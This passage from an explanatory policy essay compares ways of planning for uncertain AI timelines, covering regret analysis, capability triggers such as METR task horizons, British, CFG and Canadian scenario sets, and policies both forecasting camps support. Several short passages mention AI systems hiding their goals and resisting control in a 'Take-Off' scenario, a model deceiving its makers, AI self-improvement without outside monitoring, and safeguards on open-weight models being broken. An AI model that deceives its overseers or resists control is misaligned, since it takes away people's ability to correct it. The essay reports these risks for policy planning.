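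All this depends on the triggers working. If they go off too late, the loss from capacity-building with short timelines might be 90 instead of 45. Its regret would then be 70, and urgent restrictions would be the better choice with a regret of 40. Capacity-building would also never have the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of short timelines. The two policies have equal regret if the triggers have a one-in-three chance of being late, because the loss from capacity-building with short timelines then averages 60.

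Another defect of the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose someone adds a total ban on AI, with a loss of 0 if timelines are short and 200 if they are long. Its largest regret is 200, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss with short timelines from 20 to 0, which raises capacity-building's largest regret to 45, and urgent restrictions become the preferred option. The decision can therefore depend on who draws up the list of options.

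People are also likely to misjudge the losses. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI causes a disaster, everyone will see that the government failed to prepare. The harm from regulating too early is harder to see. Rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back AI tools for defence and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A planner may therefore underestimate the losses from urgent restrictions if timelines are long, which would make the restrictions look better in the table than they are.

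### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. The researchers suggest that different kinds of policy should respond to different evidence.

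| Kind of policy | When to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise, tests of AI systems, tracking of trends, forums for international coordination | Now, on any timeline | They may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years |
| Security and safety measures | When a system shows a dangerous ability, even before its release | Officials need access to unreleased systems |
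| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and starting wastes money |
| Help for workers | When wages, jobs or productivity change | Retraining and benefit systems take years to build |

For security, they advise officials to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing programme too early does much less harm than not having one when it is needed. Help for workers can follow the evidence more closely. But if AI replaces many kinds of office work at once, there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for, so governments need to set up benefit systems and find funding beforehand.

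Their treatment of innovation is more doubtful, because a policy can look robust just because the planners left out the scenarios in which it does harm. They want the United States to keep supporting AI research and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline, partly to preserve its lead. Someone who fears misaligned AI would say that faster American development adds to the danger if timelines are short, which is why Kokotajlo wants companies to use less of their computing power for AI research.

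### Which triggers have events already met?

The RAND review gives two examples of events that should make officials reconsider plans based on long timelines. One is an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI has come close to the software trigger. By February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, according to METR figures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take a little over two more doublings. If each takes four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, AI would reach 80 hours around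 the end of 2026. However, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours, so a government relying on them might not know when AI had met the trigger.

Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on what counts as research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By that measure, AI is about halfway to the trigger. But Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, so a trigger based on code would have been met months earlier. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

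Some of the review's descriptions of indicators in early 2026 were soon out of date. It put AI well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch AI considered that tier too easy to be useful, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The review also described models as having only a limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in areas such as cybersecurity. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

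The evidence on jobs is weaker. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Under RAND's approach, governments had good reason to tighten security in 2026, but less reason to start large programmes for displaced workers other than the youngest.

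### How early does a trigger have to be?

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose officials want new rules in place before AI can complete projects that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. The 160-hour threshold is arbitrary, but the calculation works for any level. The table gives the task length at which officials would have to start preparing.

| Time needed to prepare | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
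|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 29 months | 1 hour | 9 hours |

Green-Lowe estimated that an AI law with strong support from both parties would take 29 months. With the faster doubling time, Congress would have had to begin when AI could do one-hour tasks, which, judging by METR's tests, was in early 2025. The 18-month trigger would have gone off by February 2026. A trigger set at tasks that take two working weeks gives only four months' notice. Officials might have longer if, as Naam argues, AI does worse on real work than on METR's tests, but they couldn't count on the extra time.

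Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, and would instead use the indicators to guide regular reviews. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without causing a dramatic change in policy. Experts disagree about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Regular reviews are sensible for costly measures, but a review could take up much of a four-month warning. Governments could let the indicators automatically trigger cheap, reversible steps, such as extra tests or reports to a regulator, and keep the reviews for restrictions.

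Triggers also need someone to enforce them. AI companies' safety policies contain their own triggers, and OpenAI did limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities after the model reached the Critical level. But in February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had doubted that a company would necessarily stop if it crossed its own safety threshold unprepared.

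### Three sets of scenarios

The table below compares CFG's scenarios with two sets that governments helped to produce. The British government's set came out on 15 June 2026. The Canadian set comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop, whose roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

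| | British government | CFG | Canadian workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of work | 2026 update of a set made in 2023 | August 2024 to April 2025 | Workshop in March 2025, report in 2026 |
| Main axes | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several | Capability, human control, number of leading developers |
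| Scenarios | Five | Five, each with two endings | Five, from 30 combinations |
| Probabilities | Outside its scope | Considered, then left out | None; the organisers chose extreme and neglected futures |
| Policies known to have changed | None | None | None |

The last row doesn't mean that nobody used the scenarios. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, writes that departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies, but doesn't name a policy that changed. CFG has also briefed officials. A department that drops a bad idea after such a test has no reason to announce it, so the scenarios may have had more effect than the public record shows.

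The five British scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its goals. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and test how they would fare. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the questions the Office suggests, including where a plan fails and what a department would need to measure to know which scenario was unfolding.

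For example, a department might plan to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In "Slow Burn", relatively few people lose their jobs, so a modest scheme may be enough. In "Augmented Growth", the economy creates many new jobs for retrained workers. The plan fails in "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad, so there are fewer jobs to train people for and less tax revenue to support them. The department could add income support to the plan, with a way to fund it, to start if office employment falls faster than a stated rate. The revised plan would still fail in "Take-Off", where AI systems resist control, a problem no employment policy can solve.

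The British scenario set leaves out an important combination, high capability with low adoption. It acknowledges that this could happen but generally assumes that more capable AI will also be more widely used. A department could therefore pass all five tests and still be unprepared for a future that, according to Sarma and colleagues, especially worries some people.

CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team removed the combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest. Some of these choices are debatable. The team dropped futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, rather than because it thought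 those futures unlikely. It also dropped an arms race without automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. Yet belief in a missile gap helped drive an arms race even though the Soviet lead didn't exist, so governments might also race towards an AI breakthrough that never comes.

Three of the five Canadian scenarios include superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers thought officials had neglected such extreme futures and that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. This justifies studying those scenarios, but readers might mistake their share of the set for a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030.

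They divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The usual advice is to adopt the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets. They think AI may move too fast for this, and that governments may have to adopt both as soon as possible. But some of the bets conflict, so officials can prepare for them all without being able to fully carry them all out at once. If AI stalls, they want governments to remove rules that slow its adoption. If it keeps advancing, they want countries to be ready to agree on limits to how much of society they automate.

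### Policies that both camps support

Supporters of a policy can also test it by asking people with a very different view of the future whether they would accept it. Members of the AI 2027 and "normal technology" teams did this in their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

They all accept that AI could still be failing at some routine tasks at the end of the decade, that it will matter at least as much as the internet, and that alignment is unsolved. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that safety can't rest on training alone, and they support the following policies:

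- keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own
- making developers be open about their work
- independent audits
- government capacity to track what the industry is doing
- preventing AI from improving itself without outside monitoring
- encouraging useful AI to spread through the economy

The two camps can want the same measure for different reasons. An auditor might find signs that a model is deceiving its makers, which would matter most to Kokotajlo, or an ordinary fault that makes it unsafe in a hospital, which would matter to Narayanan even if superintelligence never comes. Wider use of AI brings economic benefits and gives outsiders more experience of what the systems can do, which would make it harder for a company to hide a sudden advance.

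The Canadian list of "no regrets" measures is very similar. It includes transparency, protection for whistleblowers, and encouraging people to use reliable AI while keeping unreliable AI out of critical systems. RAND's list of policies for any timeline includes expertise and testing. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* also recommends more technical expertise in government, along with faster policy-making and scenarios with specific numbers.

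Most of these measures help governments find out what is happening. They don't settle how a government should respond to bad news, such as whether to license developers, restrict open-weight models or negotiate a slowdown with China, and the two camps differ most on these questions. In the regret table, a government that adopted only the common measures would be building capacity without having decided what actions its triggers would set off.

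### What can still go wrong

The agreement between these lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. CFG's 20 outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian report. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on the RAND review. CFG also generally used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. CFG invited people from government, universities and civil society but excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry, to avoid commercial influence. This doesn't protect the scenarios from errors that AI forecasters share.

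The scenarios' short time horizon is a likely blind spot. The British and Canadian scenarios describe the world in 2030, and CFG's end no more than a few years later. Slower progress appears as a plateau or a stall, so none of the sets follows a steady advance to AGI in 2045. The British report looks ahead to 2040 after each scenario, but only briefly. Officials can use these sets to test emergency powers in detail, but not a school curriculum or a research programme that would take 20 years to produce results.

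Participants' assumptions about each country also affect what they conclude from a scenario. When the Canadian participants imagined that the United States alone controlled superintelligence, they discussed both benefits and dangers. When they imagined that China did, they found no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Some reassured themselves that the United States was an ally with similar values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed that alliance, some could only suggest hoping to stay on good terms with the United States.

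People who are given several scenarios may still choose a favourite, as many users of climate pathways did with RCP8.5. The British government suggests that departments pick a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. This is a good way to find useful projects, as long as departments don't start to expect the future they want. McLean also hopes that all departments will use the five scenarios as a shared baseline. That would make their plans easier to compare, but any future missing from the set would then be missing from every department's plans. Ministers could reduce both risks by refusing to approve a plan until the department had described futures in which the plan fails, including at least one that the department had written itself.

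Hedging can also mean acting too late, because some decisions can't wait until it is clear which scenario is happening. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, progress is slowing when a leading company makes one last, enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, and cheap open-weight models bring AI to people's phones and local businesses with little harm. In the other, it succeeds, and within months a rival publishes the weights of an equally powerful model with safeguards against misuse. By December, researchers have broken the safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments, and the major powers ban publishing such models only after copies have spread everywhere.

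If a government waited for serious attacks before restricting powerful open-weight models, it would be acting after the release, when it could no longer recall the model. If it restricted them early, it could lift the restriction later, but it would delay cheap, useful AI in scenarios where the models would have done little harm. Planners can compare these outcomes in advance, but they would have to choose before the model finished training.
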